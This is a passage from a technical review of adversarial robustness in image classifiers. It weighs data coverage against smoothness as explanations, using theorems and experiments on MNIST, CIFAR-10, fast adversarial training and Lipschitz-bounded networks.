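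Average accuracy on the squares rose from 0.94 to 0.99 at codimension 10 and from 0.87 to 0.92 at codimension 500. On MNIST it rose from 0.67 to 0.81, and at ε = 0.4 the new network kept 76.3% accuracy against 2.6% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. That comparison is a bit unfair, since their network was trained for ε = 0.3. Ordinary adversarial training with ε = 0.4 and enough epochs reached an average of 0.76, so most of the gain came from allowing larger alterations. On CIFAR-10 both methods scored 0.29, and the Voronoi version had lower clean accuracy. These results fit the coverage explanation for the squares and MNIST, but not for photographs. They also don't count against smoothing, because training against larger alterations penalises changes in the output over a wider area.

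### How many points a guarantee takes

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* contains two theorems on how many training points robustness requires. One shows that a problem can be easy to learn accurately but still need exponentially many points to learn robustly.

The proof constructs such a problem for any number of training points n, using log₂ n + 7 dimensions, rounded up. For n = 50,000, this is 23 dimensions. The first 22 numbers of each input are randomly +1 or −1, so they form a corner of a 22-dimensional cube. An arbitrary rule labels each of the cube's 4.2 million corners. The last number is tiny, and its sign matches the label.

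A classifier that uses only the last number has perfect clean accuracy, but an adversary can defeat it by setting that number to zero. A classifier that rounds each of the first 22 numbers to +1 or −1 and then applies the rule is perfectly robust, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. But a learner has to see every corner to learn the rule. A training set of 50,000 points includes at most 1.2% of the corners, and once the last number is zero, no learner can do better than guess on the rest. Averaged over all possible rules, robust accuracy stays below 51%.

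Adversarial training can't fill the sampling gaps at the unseen corners, because every point in a ball of radius less than 1 around one corner is closer to that corner than to any other. A smoother model wouldn't help either, because the label at one corner gives no information about the label at the next. The example is therefore equally a problem for both explanations. If adversarial training works on photographs, it must be because photographs have some regularity that this example lacks, although the paper's experiments suggest that CIFAR-10 has a milder version of the same problem.

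The other theorem gives how many training points are always enough. Suppose each input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and some classifier stays correct whenever no number changes by more than δ. Then 37⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ training points give an average robust accuracy of at least 99% at ε = δ/2. The proof again uses nearest neighbour, with the distance between two inputs defined as the largest difference in any coordinate.

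1. Two inputs with different labels are at least 2δ apart. Otherwise some point would lie within δ of both, and the robust classifier would have to give it two labels.
2. Cut the space into boxes with sides of length δ. If a test input shares a box with a training point, they are at most δ apart and have the same label.
3. An alteration of δ/2 leaves that training point at most 3δ/2 away, and every training point with another label at least 3δ/2 away. The nearest neighbour still has the right label (up to ties).
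4. If a box holds a share p of the data, the chance that a test input falls in it and no training point does is at most p·e⁻ⁿᵖ. This is never more than 1/(en), whatever p is. Adding up all ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ boxes, with n equal to 37 times their number, gives a total just under 1%.

Very rare boxes matter little in this argument because test inputs seldom fall in them, and common boxes almost never stay empty.

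For the usual CIFAR-10 setting of ε = 8/255, δ is 16/255 and d is 3,072, so the bound is 37 × 16³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁰⁰ points. A 200-epoch run produces only 10⁷ altered images.

This number is sufficient but probably far larger than necessary, because it allows for data spread over the whole cube, and photographs occupy very little of it. The paper also measured how the distance from a test image to its nearest training image shrinks as the training set grows. By this measure, CIFAR-10 behaved like data with only about 28 dimensions. Even then, doubling the training set brings the nearest image just 2.4% closer, and reaching a distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images. Altered copies can't replace natural images for closing this distance, because a copy can be at most ε closer to a test image than the original was.

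### Enclosing a region instead of filling it

These counts are so large partly because nearest neighbour relies on very few assumptions about the labels between the points. In *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) set a more lenient requirement. They asked how many added points guarantee that every classifier of a given kind leaves some margin around the original training points if it labels all the points correctly.

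A classifier with a straight boundary needs at least d + 1 added points, where d is the number of input dimensions, or 3,073 points for CIFAR-10. That many can force the largest possible margin if whoever places them already knows the best boundary. The added points only have to enclose a region, because a straight boundary can't cross that region without separating some of the points from the rest. If the classifier gives all the enclosing points the same label, it also gives that label to everything inside.

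Random points enclose a region very inefficiently. If N random points lie at distance r from the training points, then with probability 1 − p the guaranteed margin is at most

$$r\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N + 2\ln(1/p)}{d}}$$

In 3,072 dimensions, 10 million random points placed at distance r guarantee a margin of no more than about 0.12r (with p = 0.01). Guaranteeing 0.5r would take roughly 10¹⁶⁷ points. The remedy is to place the points much further out than the desired margin. Rajput and colleagues showed that r can be up to roughly √(d/ln N) times the best margin before the added points of the two classes become too mixed to separate. At about that distance, a number of points proportional to nd² is enough to guarantee a fixed fraction of the best margin.

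They extended the analysis to curved boundaries by assuming that a classifier gives one label to everything between nearby points that share that label. A positive margin may then require d + 1 added points around every training point, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10, which is only fifteen times as many as a 200-epoch run uses. The margin could be tiny, though, because the largest ball that fits among d + 1 evenly spaced points at distance r has a radius of r/d, or r/3,072 for CIFAR-10. The guarantee also covers only the training images, so it is much weaker than the one that needs 10³⁷⁰⁰ points.

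Adversarial training chooses its points better because it searches for the worst point in the ball around each training example. If the boundary is straight and that point is on the correct side, the whole ball is too. One point per example is then enough at any given moment, although the worst point moves whenever the boundary does. How well this carries over to a network depends on how straight its boundary is within the ball.

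### Random noise against chosen points

The geometry of random points explains why noise can help if there is enough of it. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) considered a linear classifier that gets 1% of noisy copies of an image wrong when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value. Its boundary is 0.23 away from the image, whatever the number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than twenty times as far.

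The networks they measured had boundaries at about the distance this linear formula predicts. In flat slices through image space, an error found by adding noise and an error found by PGD often lay in the same connected region. This fits the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples fill broad regions.

Ford and colleagues then trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise. It became more robust to small adversarial changes, but not as robust as the adversarially trained network. Goodfellow and colleagues had found almost no benefit from random changes, probably because they kept those changes within the same ε as the attack.

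Training on mild noise and adversarial training did about equally well on a benchmark of ordinary corruptions such as blur and snow. Mean accuracy was 81.2% with noise, 80.9% with adversarial training and 76.3% with standard training. However, noise training did worse than adversarial training on worst-case corruptions. We would expect these results if the direction of an added point matters more than how much space the points occupy. They are also consistent with the fact that random noise constrains the slope much less than adversarial training does.

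Neither kind of added point helped with every change to the images. Under the most severe reduction in contrast, the standard network was right 85.7% of the time, the adversarially trained one 55.3% and the noise-trained one 19.4%. The coverage explanation predicts that protection weakens with distance from the added points, but it doesn't predict that accuracy would fall so far below the standard network's.

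### When single-step training collapses

The clearest evidence on whether coverage of the ball is what matters comes from a form of adversarial training that uses less compute but sometimes fails. It replaces PGD with the fast gradient sign method, which moves from the image to a corner of its perturbation ball in one step. That corner is the worst point in the ball if the gradient of the loss is the same throughout the ball.

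In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked such a run on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against the single-step attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The network now correctly labelled most of the corners chosen by the single-step attack, even for test images, but PGD could find an error elsewhere in every ball. The number of added points per epoch and their distance from the images had not changed.

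The shape of the loss had changed. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, which is the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its ball. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear there and about 0 if the two directions are unrelated. It dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. They produced the same collapse in a network with one layer and four filters, where one filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

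Starting the single step from a random point in the ball delays the collapse, and one hypothesis was that it does so by adding interior points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running ordinary ten-step PGD and then moving every resulting point to a corner, so that the network never trained on an interior point. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for unmodified PGD and a final value of zero for single-step training, which also uses only corners.

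Adversarial training's success is hard to explain as literal coverage of the input space. The ball around a CIFAR-10 image has 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, corners. A run of 30 epochs, the length used in the main comparison, visits at most 30 of them per image. Evidently the choice of corners matters a great deal, and training doesn't need to include points from the interior.

GradAlign, a proposed fix, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment. The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, not its size, so it makes the loss smooth in the sense of low curvature without forcing a small Lipschitz constant. It also doesn't require the network to label any additional points correctly.

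Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, found a simpler fix. They add random noise of up to 3ε to each image and take the single adversarial step from the noisy image, so many of the training points lie well outside the original ball. Their CIFAR-10 results are below, with robust accuracy measured by Croce and Hein's four-attack ensemble and training time given relative to standard training.

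| Training method | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 16/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 47.3% | 25.5% | about 11 |
| Single step | 0.0% | 0.0% | about 2 |
| Single step, random start | 42.9% | 0.0% | about 2 |
| Single step with GradAlign | 43.8% | 18.6% | about 8 |
| Single step with added noise | 44.5% | 21.2% | about 2 |

Niu and colleagues argued against attributing the success of added noise to better coverage of the input space. They tried three other ways of creating extra training images: blanking out patches, blending pairs of images, and pasting part of one image into another. With ε = 16/255, all three left robust accuracy at zero. Only noise increased gradient alignment, and it did so in standard training too.

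The comparison is imperfect because patched and blended images lie far from the originals and so never filled the ball. The noise may have helped by filling nearby space, by keeping the loss close to linear, or by doing both, with the first causing the second. Linearity is the more likely explanation, because GradAlign achieves nearly the same robustness without the extra points, and PGD does better than both without any interior points. When the loss is close to linear, the single-step corner is a good stand-in for the worst point in the ball.

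### What the network has to supply

Because the model is nearly linear within each ball, adding a few labelled corners can protect the rest of that ball. The added points still don't cover the balls around test images, which almost never overlap with those around training images.

Ford and colleagues measured this gap for random noise. They trained a network for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 images, adding fresh noise of standard deviation 0.15 each time an image was used. The network labelled 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. There were almost no errors left for more noisy copies of the training images to correct.

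The two gaps also seem to need different remedies. Late in long runs of PGD training, robust accuracy on test images slowly declines. Niu and colleagues found that training on blended, blanked-out and pasted images reduced this decline but did not prevent the single-step collapse. Adding noise prevented the collapse but did little to reduce the decline. Points close to an image can teach the network to treat that image's ball consistently, but the network probably needs more varied images, or a better way of generalising from the ones it has, to classify the next image's ball correctly.

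## Do adversarially trained models fail where training data are thin?

Adversarially trained models fail more often on inputs that resemble few training images, as the coverage explanation predicts. But these inputs also tend to look like members of another class, and most studies don't separate the two properties. The best-known experiment changes the contrast of handwritten digits, but it probably measures how abruptly protection ends outside the perturbation balls used in training, rather than the effect of thin data. The main experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used networks that are small by current standards.

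### Distance from the training images

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, argued that adversarial training protects test images near the training set and leaves "blind spots" elsewhere. These blind spots are regions that the training sample missed, and often regions where images are rare in general.

Raw pixel distance is a poor measure of how alike two photographs are, so they compared features, the numbers a trained network computes for each image at one of its last layers. They measured a test image's distance from the training set as the average Euclidean distance between its features and those of the five nearest training images. They then attacked test images that several adversarially trained networks classified correctly, including the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, and grouped the results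 by distance.

The attack success rate rose with distance on every dataset. On CIFAR-10 the trend was much the same with 10, 100 or 1,000 neighbours instead of five. It also didn't matter much whether the features came from an adversarially trained network or a standard one.

This correlation could have another explanation. The late layers of a network cluster the images of each class, so an ambiguous image, such as a cat that looks a bit like a dog, tends to land between clusters, far from most training images and close to the decision boundary. An attack might succeed on it even if the training set contained plenty of equally ambiguous cats, and the comparison doesn't control for this.

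Zhang and colleagues also compared whole datasets, adding Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The divergence in the table below is zero if training and test images have the same distribution of features.

| Dataset | ε (pixels from 0 to 1) | Divergence between training and test features | Average distance | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.42 | 6.4% | 86.1% |
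| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.119 | 0.40 | 9.7% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.571 | 0.67 | 37.9% | 87.0% |

Attack success follows the divergence and not clean accuracy, which they took as support for their view. But they used a different ε for each dataset, and chose a small one for Fashion-MNIST because a larger one reduced accuracy too much. In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) trained networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with the same settings. Robust accuracy was 95.1% on MNIST and 65.3% on Fashion-MNIST, which reverses the order of the first two rows. The remaining evidence is that CIFAR-10 is harder than two much simpler datasets, but it differs from them in many ways besides how well its training set covers its test set.

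### Digits with less contrast

The second experiment of Zhang and colleagues changes the images instead of sorting them. With pixels running from −0.5 (black) to 0.5 (white), they replaced each pixel x of an MNIST test digit with

$$x' = \alpha x + \beta$$

where α is slightly below 1 and β is zero or slightly above it. On the scale from 0 to 1, setting α = 0.9 and β = 0 turns the black background from 0 into 0.05 and a white stroke from 1 into 0.95. The digits stay perfectly readable, and the adversarially trained network still classified at least 98.1% of them correctly at every setting. Yet the attack success rate rose from 9.7% on the original digits to 99.95% at α = 0.7 and β = 0.15.

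They concluded that the change moves digits into blind spots, but their own distance measure doesn't support this. At α = 0.7 without a shift, the attack succeeded on 98.6% of digits, but their distances from the training set had hardly changed. They said this would make such images hard to detect. It also means that distance from the training set, which was associated with failure in their first experiment, can't explain failure in their second.

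Some of the rise comes from lost contrast. If the gap between ink and paper shrinks to 0.9, a change of 0.3 per pixel is a larger share of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted successes within a limit of αε. At α = 0.9 without a shift, the attack success rate is 75.2% at the old limit of 0.3 but 15.2% at the rescaled limit of 0.27, so most of the rise at this setting disappears.

Contrast doesn't explain the rest, though. Adding a shift of 0.05 at α = 0.9 leaves contrast unchanged but raises attack success within 0.27 from 15.2% to 82.5%.

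A learned pixel threshold would explain both effects. The background of a training digit is black, and ε was 0.3, so adversarial training never produced a background pixel brighter than 0.3. A network could resist every attack used in training by treating values up to about 0.3 as black, and nothing in training required a higher threshold. Rescaling brightens the background before the attack, so the attack can raise it above the threshold. The next table sorts all thirteen MNIST results by the brightest value an attacked background pixel can reach.

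| α | β | Background before the attack | Attack limit | Brightest background reachable | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.2% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 82.45% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 93.65% |
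| 0.8 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 94.85% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.45% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 98.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 99.55% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 99.95% |

The attack success rate never falls as this one number rises, whatever the contrast. The Fashion-MNIST results follow the same order, with one exception of less than a percentage point. The order also holds for an MNIST network trained with a certified defence, a method that tries to prove robustness at each training image. With ε = 0.1, attack success on this network rose from 2.15% on the original digits to 80.7% when the background could reach 0.19.

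Any pixel can differ from the original, unscaled test digit by at most the brightness of the brightest reachable background. Much of the experiment therefore amounts to an ordinary attack on the original digit with a larger ε than in training. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had already found that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues fails against such attacks.

Low contrast doesn't make digits fragile if the network has trained on it. Ding and colleagues rescaled MNIST by factors between 0.93 and 0.97, trained new networks on the result, and got robust accuracies of about 95%, the same as for the original digits. With pure black-and-white digits, they still got 98.5% at a factor of 0.79. They used a different network and attack from Zhang and colleagues, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they are consistent with the explanation that training had put the cut-off in the wrong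 place for grey backgrounds.

Protection ended just beyond the region where adversarial training had placed points. Both explanations predict this, since neither the added points nor the equivalent smoothness penalty reaches further than ε. The experiment is weak evidence about regions where natural data are thin, because its grey-background digits are off-support. They look natural to a person, but the process that produced MNIST never generates them. A larger ε or a few thousand training digits on grey backgrounds would probably have helped, but even a million more on black backgrounds probably would not.

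### Atypical images

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, used a more direct measure of thin data. They worked mainly with CIFAR-100, which has photographs like those of CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, and scored each training image by its memorization value:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x_i) = \Pr[\,x_i \text{ classified correctly} \mid x_i \text{ in the training set}\,] - \Pr[\,x_i \text{ classified correctly} \mid x_i \text{ left out}\,]$$

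The probabilities are over repeated runs of standard training. A high value means that the network does not learn to classify the image correctly from the other training images. Xu and colleagues called a training image atypical if its value was above 0.15, as it was for about 40% of CIFAR-100. They called a test image atypical if removing a single atypical training image of the same class lowered the probability of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points.

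On the atypical training images, adversarial training reached about 100% clean accuracy, and robust accuracy reached about 80% in a smaller network and nearly 100% in a larger one. On atypical test images, clean accuracy climbed towards 40% during training, but robust accuracy stayed near 10% throughout. Training on labelled points in the ball around an atypical image made the model robust within that ball but barely improved robustness on similar test images.

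At the point in training with the highest overall robust accuracy, the smaller network's robust accuracy was 59.0% on typical test images and 7.7% on atypical ones. Part of this gap exists because the network was already less accurate on atypical images without an attack, at 29.5% compared with 90.6% on typical ones. Among the images it classified correctly before the attack, the gap is smaller but still large, with about 65% of the typical images and 26% of the atypical ones still classified correctly under attack. The same calculation for 50 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a set of slightly larger photographs, gives 87% and 23%.

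These results fit the prediction that models fail where data are thin. Another experiment by Xu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the coverage explanation. They trained networks on typical CIFAR-100 images, with and without the roughly 20,000 atypical ones. In adversarial training, adding the atypical images lowered robust accuracy on typical test images from 52% to 44% and clean accuracy from 92% to 85%. Adding them caused no such harm in standard training.

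Their explanation is that some atypical images resemble another class. One plate in CIFAR-100 looks very much like an apple. Adversarial training has to label this image and everything in its perturbation ball "plate", which puts a patch of "plate" where apples would normally be. If this is right, extra labelled points in a thin region can reduce robustness in a dense one. The smoothing explanation accounts for this more easily, since the boundary must bend sharply around every such exception. But apple-like plates would cause the same problem even if the training set contained hundreds of them, so the experiment doesn't separate rarity from ambiguity any better than the distance measure did.

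Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, found a similar pattern in networks with standard training. They ranked images by the smallest alteration that changes the network's answer, and compared this with four other signs that an image is well represented in its dataset:

- The network's output barely changes after further training on data that leave the image out.
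- Networks of different sizes agree about the image.
- Those networks are confident about it.
- Networks still learn it under a privacy-preserving method that prevents them from memorizing single examples.

All five rankings correlated strongly, and people who had to pick the worst example from nine images tended to pick ones that ranked low.

The digit 1 in MNIST is an exception. Networks classify 1s with extremely high confidence, but a small alteration is enough to change the prediction. A lack of training data can't be the reason, because 1s are common and look much alike. A more likely reason is that a 1 has so little ink that a few extra strokes turn it into something else.

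Carlini and colleagues also trained networks on only 5,000 images each. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained on the best-represented images were more robust than networks trained mostly on outliers, and about as robust as a network trained on the whole dataset. If robustness came from filling thin regions, training on outliers should have helped more. But about a tenth of the outliers were mislabelled, ambiguous or otherwise misleading, which may explain why the networks trained on them were less robust.

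### Density and pixel values

Some studies use "density" for how tightly the natural images of a class cluster together, which has nothing to do with the size of the training set. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved that a class spread too evenly can't be robust. Suppose that every pixel value lies between 0 and 1, and let U be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, where an even spread over all possible images has density 1. Take any classifier that gives this class's label to at most half of all possible images. Then the share of the class that is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, is at least

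$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

For an even spread and ε = 1, this is 99.97%, regardless of the number of pixels, the amount of training data or the degree of smoothness.

Real photographs are far from evenly spread. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image were confined to half its range, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², and the formula would give no guarantee unless ε exceeded 18, but the usual limit of 8/255 per value allows a Euclidean distance of at most 1.7. The theorem therefore shows that low density can make robustness impossible, but not that low density is what makes CIFAR-10 hard.

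The experimental evidence on class density is weak too. Xiong and colleagues report in their survey that Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits to the size of CIFAR-10 images and still got more robust networks than on CIFAR-10. This is evidence against pixel count as the explanation, but it doesn't show that density is the cause, because the two datasets differ in many other ways. The survey also describes work by Naseer and colleagues, who found that a class's density predicts its vulnerability better than its number of examples does. But when they tried to fix the low-density classes, they identified them as the ones that the smallest alterations could defeat, which assumes that low density and vulnerability are linked.

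Ding and colleagues ran a cleaner test by keeping the number of training images, their content and their labels fixed. They pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 towards 0 or 1, which makes the colours harsher, then trained and tested new networks on the altered images. At a moderate setting, robust accuracy rose from 43.2% to 78.1%, while the clean accuracy of standard training fell only from 95.0% to 93.3%. Conversely, adding a grey blur around MNIST digits lowered robust accuracy from 95.1% to 83.1% and left the clean accuracy of standard training at about 99%. Having only 50,000 training images can't be the whole reason robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low, since changing the pixel values nearly doubled it without adding any images.

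They tried two geometric explanations and rejected both as incomplete. One was the volume of the perturbation ball. Pixels at the edge of the allowed range can move in only one direction, so at the most extreme setting the usable part of each ball was smaller by a factor of about 2²⁹⁸⁸. But when they restored the full ball by letting the attack leave the allowed range, robust accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 79.4%. This agrees with evidence from single-step training that the ball's volume matters little.

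The other explanation was that harsher colours move the classes further apart. Ding and colleagues made three versions of MNIST with the same average distance between classes, and robust accuracy still differed: 91.3% for blurred digits, 94.6% for rescaled originals and 98.6% for rescaled black-and-white digits.

They left the effect unexplained. Pixel thresholds could again plausibly explain it, because a network can undo a small change by rounding if nearly every natural value is close to 0 or 1. Results from reducing Fashion-MNIST to black-and-white outlines fit this idea. The reduction discarded information and lowered the clean accuracy of standard training from 92.7% to 88.3%, but it raised robust accuracy from 65.3% to 86.6%.

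### Errors in the middle of the data

The main counterexample to the idea that adversarial examples occur only where training data are thin uses artificial data. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) drew points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and labeled each point by its sphere. The data are spread evenly over each sphere, so there are no rare regions.

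After standard training on 50 million different points, a network with two hidden layers made no errors on 20 million test points. Gilmer and colleagues attacked it with a version of PGD that returns to the sphere after every step, so each altered point is as natural as the original and keeps its true label. They still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

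Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, took this to refute the claim that adversarial examples must lie in low-density regions. It does refute the claim for natural data, but it doesn't rule out sampling gaps, because 50 million points are very few in 500 dimensions. A new point on the inner sphere is typically about 1.2 away from the nearest training point, so almost all of the sphere is a sampling gap, yet the network classifies nearly all of it correctly.

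Why should such rare errors be so close to everything? Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative bell curve. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of at most about 0.10. Doubling that distance requires an error rate about 6,000 times lower. The networks they trained came close to this limit, so their boundaries were about as good as their error rates allowed.

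The limit doesn't apply to images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data but lies 6.59 away from the average digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so an MNIST network could become much more robust without becoming more accurate.

Whether 50 million points were enough depended on the model. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that squares its hidden values and adds them up, so that its boundary is always an ellipsoid:

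$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

Here the zᵢ are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The boundary separates the spheres perfectly if every αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. With 50 million training points, all 500 αᵢ were in this range, and there were no adversarial examples. With one million, most were outside it. The network still made no errors on 20 million test points, because the values that were too high and those that were too low cancelled out for almost every input. To cause an error, an attack only has to move the input towards directions where these values don't cancel out.

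More data thus removed the adversarial examples from one model, but the same amount didn't remove them from another. Gal and Smith noted that a model with rotational symmetry built in would need just two training points, one on each sphere. None of these networks was adversarially trained, so the results don't show where adversarial training would fail. But they do show that the number of points needed to cover a region well depends on how far the model correctly extends each label beyond its training point.

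## Does more data help when smoothness is held fixed?

More data helps even when smoothness is held fixed. Among networks with the same cap on their Lipschitz constant (their maximum slope), certified robust accuracy rises by about five percentage points each time the training set doubles. Extra images have also brought large gains in adversarial training since 2019. But the same images don't make a network robust under standard training, so something else must produce robustness, and data probably determine how well it carries over to new images.

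### Why robustness can need more examples than accuracy

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a problem simple enough to solve on paper. Two classes form round clouds in d dimensions, one centred at a point θ and the other at −θ. θ lies at distance √d from the origin, so a typical coordinate of θ is about 1 in size. Each example is its class centre plus Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation σ in every coordinate is a small constant times d^(1/4).

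The learner flips the sign of every example from the second class, averages all the examples into a vector w, and labels a new input x by the sign of w · x. A single example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%. For a robust error of 1% against changes of up to ε per coordinate, the number of examples n that a learner needs lies in the range

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

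where c and c′ are constants, and ε is at most ¼ but not so small that one example is still enough.

A worked case shows the effect of the extra examples. Let d = 3,072 (as in CIFAR-10), σ = 4.84 and ε = 0.25, and let each coordinate of θ be 1 or −1. With w scaled to length 1, the score w · x always has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

| Training examples | Average score for the correct class | Spread of scores | Loss of score under attack | Clean error | Robust error |
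|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 4.8 | 11.1 | about 1% | about 50% |
| 5 | 23.2 | 4.8 | 11.1 | almost 0% | below 1% |

The adversary lowers the score by the same amount in both rows. The four extra examples leave the classifier exactly as smooth as before but rotate its boundary to the correct orientation, so the points of each class lie further from it. The tilted and vertical lines on the sheet differ in the same way.

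The extra examples improve the learner's estimate of one direction, and that estimate applies to every input. They don't literally fill gaps, because a new input is never close to a training example. Two points of the same class are typically about 380 apart, more than three times the distance between the class centres.

The lower limit on n holds for every learning method, including ones with curved boundaries. After a few noisy examples, the best estimate of θ has only small coordinates, because every coordinate is still uncertain. If they are all smaller than ε, the adversary can subtract this estimate from every input of the first class and add it to every input of the second. Given only the training examples, both classes then appear to be centred at the origin, so no classifier learned from those examples can do better than guessing.

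Schmidt and colleagues also found a problem where the right kind of model needs no extra data to be robust. The inputs are all +1s and −1s, and each agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust than to be accurate. A classifier that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 needs only one example to be both, at any ε below 1. On MNIST, where the digits are nearly black and white, adding a rounding step to the network reduced the number of training examples it needed to reach a given robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same step made no noticeable difference.

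### Networks with a fixed limit on slope

The experiments in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* come closest to holding smoothness fixed in real networks. Every layer of these networks has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so each network as a whole does too. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain how this limit makes it possible to prove robustness from a single run of the network. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by more than √2 ε, no change to the input of Euclidean size up to ε can alter the answer.

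The experiments use ε = 36/255, so a correct answer counts as certified if its score is more than 0.2 above the next highest. An attack of this size is mild, since the usual limit of 8/255 per colour value allows a Euclidean distance up to twelve times as large.

The training sets were random subsets of CIFAR-10. Networks given half as many images trained for twice as many epochs to keep total compute equal. Each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified robust accuracy, up to about 62% with all 50,000 images. Longer training on a fixed set helped much less, and the benefit faded. It also mattered little whether the network was convolutional, a design suited to images, or a plain stack of fully connected layers.

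The limit on slope applies everywhere, around test images as well as training images, so a lack of smoothness can't explain why the networks trained on fewer images did worse. On test images, those networks had smaller gaps between their class scores or gave the wrong answer. Only the upper limit on slope is fixed, and a network may be flatter in places than the limit requires. But a flatter network has smaller gaps and fewer certified answers, so extra flatness wouldn't explain the gain from data.

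With settings chosen to fit the training images as tightly as possible, the fully connected network reached almost perfect certified accuracy on them at a radius of 1, seven times the usual ε. Its certified accuracy on test images was far lower. A network can evidently be smooth everywhere and robust at nearly every training image, yet still fail on new images.

The paper tentatively uses nearest neighbours to explain why the gain is five points per doubling rather than a fixed amount per thousand images. Suppose the answer for a test image depends on its few closest training images. The n-th training image then has a chance proportional to 1/n of being one of them, and the sum of 1/n grows like the logarithm of n, which rises by a fixed amount with each doubling. This account fits the coverage explanation, and test images with a close training image did tend to do better. Even if the gain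 per doubling stayed constant, reaching 95% would take almost seven more doublings, or roughly five million images. The gain will probably shrink, because the curve for MNIST flattens as it approaches 100%. Gains also shrank for networks of unchanged size in a further test with up to a million generated images.

### Directions that robust networks can't use

The paper also examines why robust learning needs so many images. It splits CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are directions in image space ordered by how much the images vary along them. It then trains new networks on images that keep only some of these directions.

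| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard network, test accuracy | Lipschitz-1 network, certified accuracy on training images | Lipschitz-1 network, certified accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |

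A standard network can reach 85% accuracy from directions that hold 2% of the variance, but a network with a slope of at most 1 can't, because images differ so little along these directions that its scores barely change. An adversary could also erase these differences by altering the image slightly. The robust network can fit the training images using the 16 strongest directions (97% certified accuracy without random cropping and flipping), but what it learns carries over poorly to test images.

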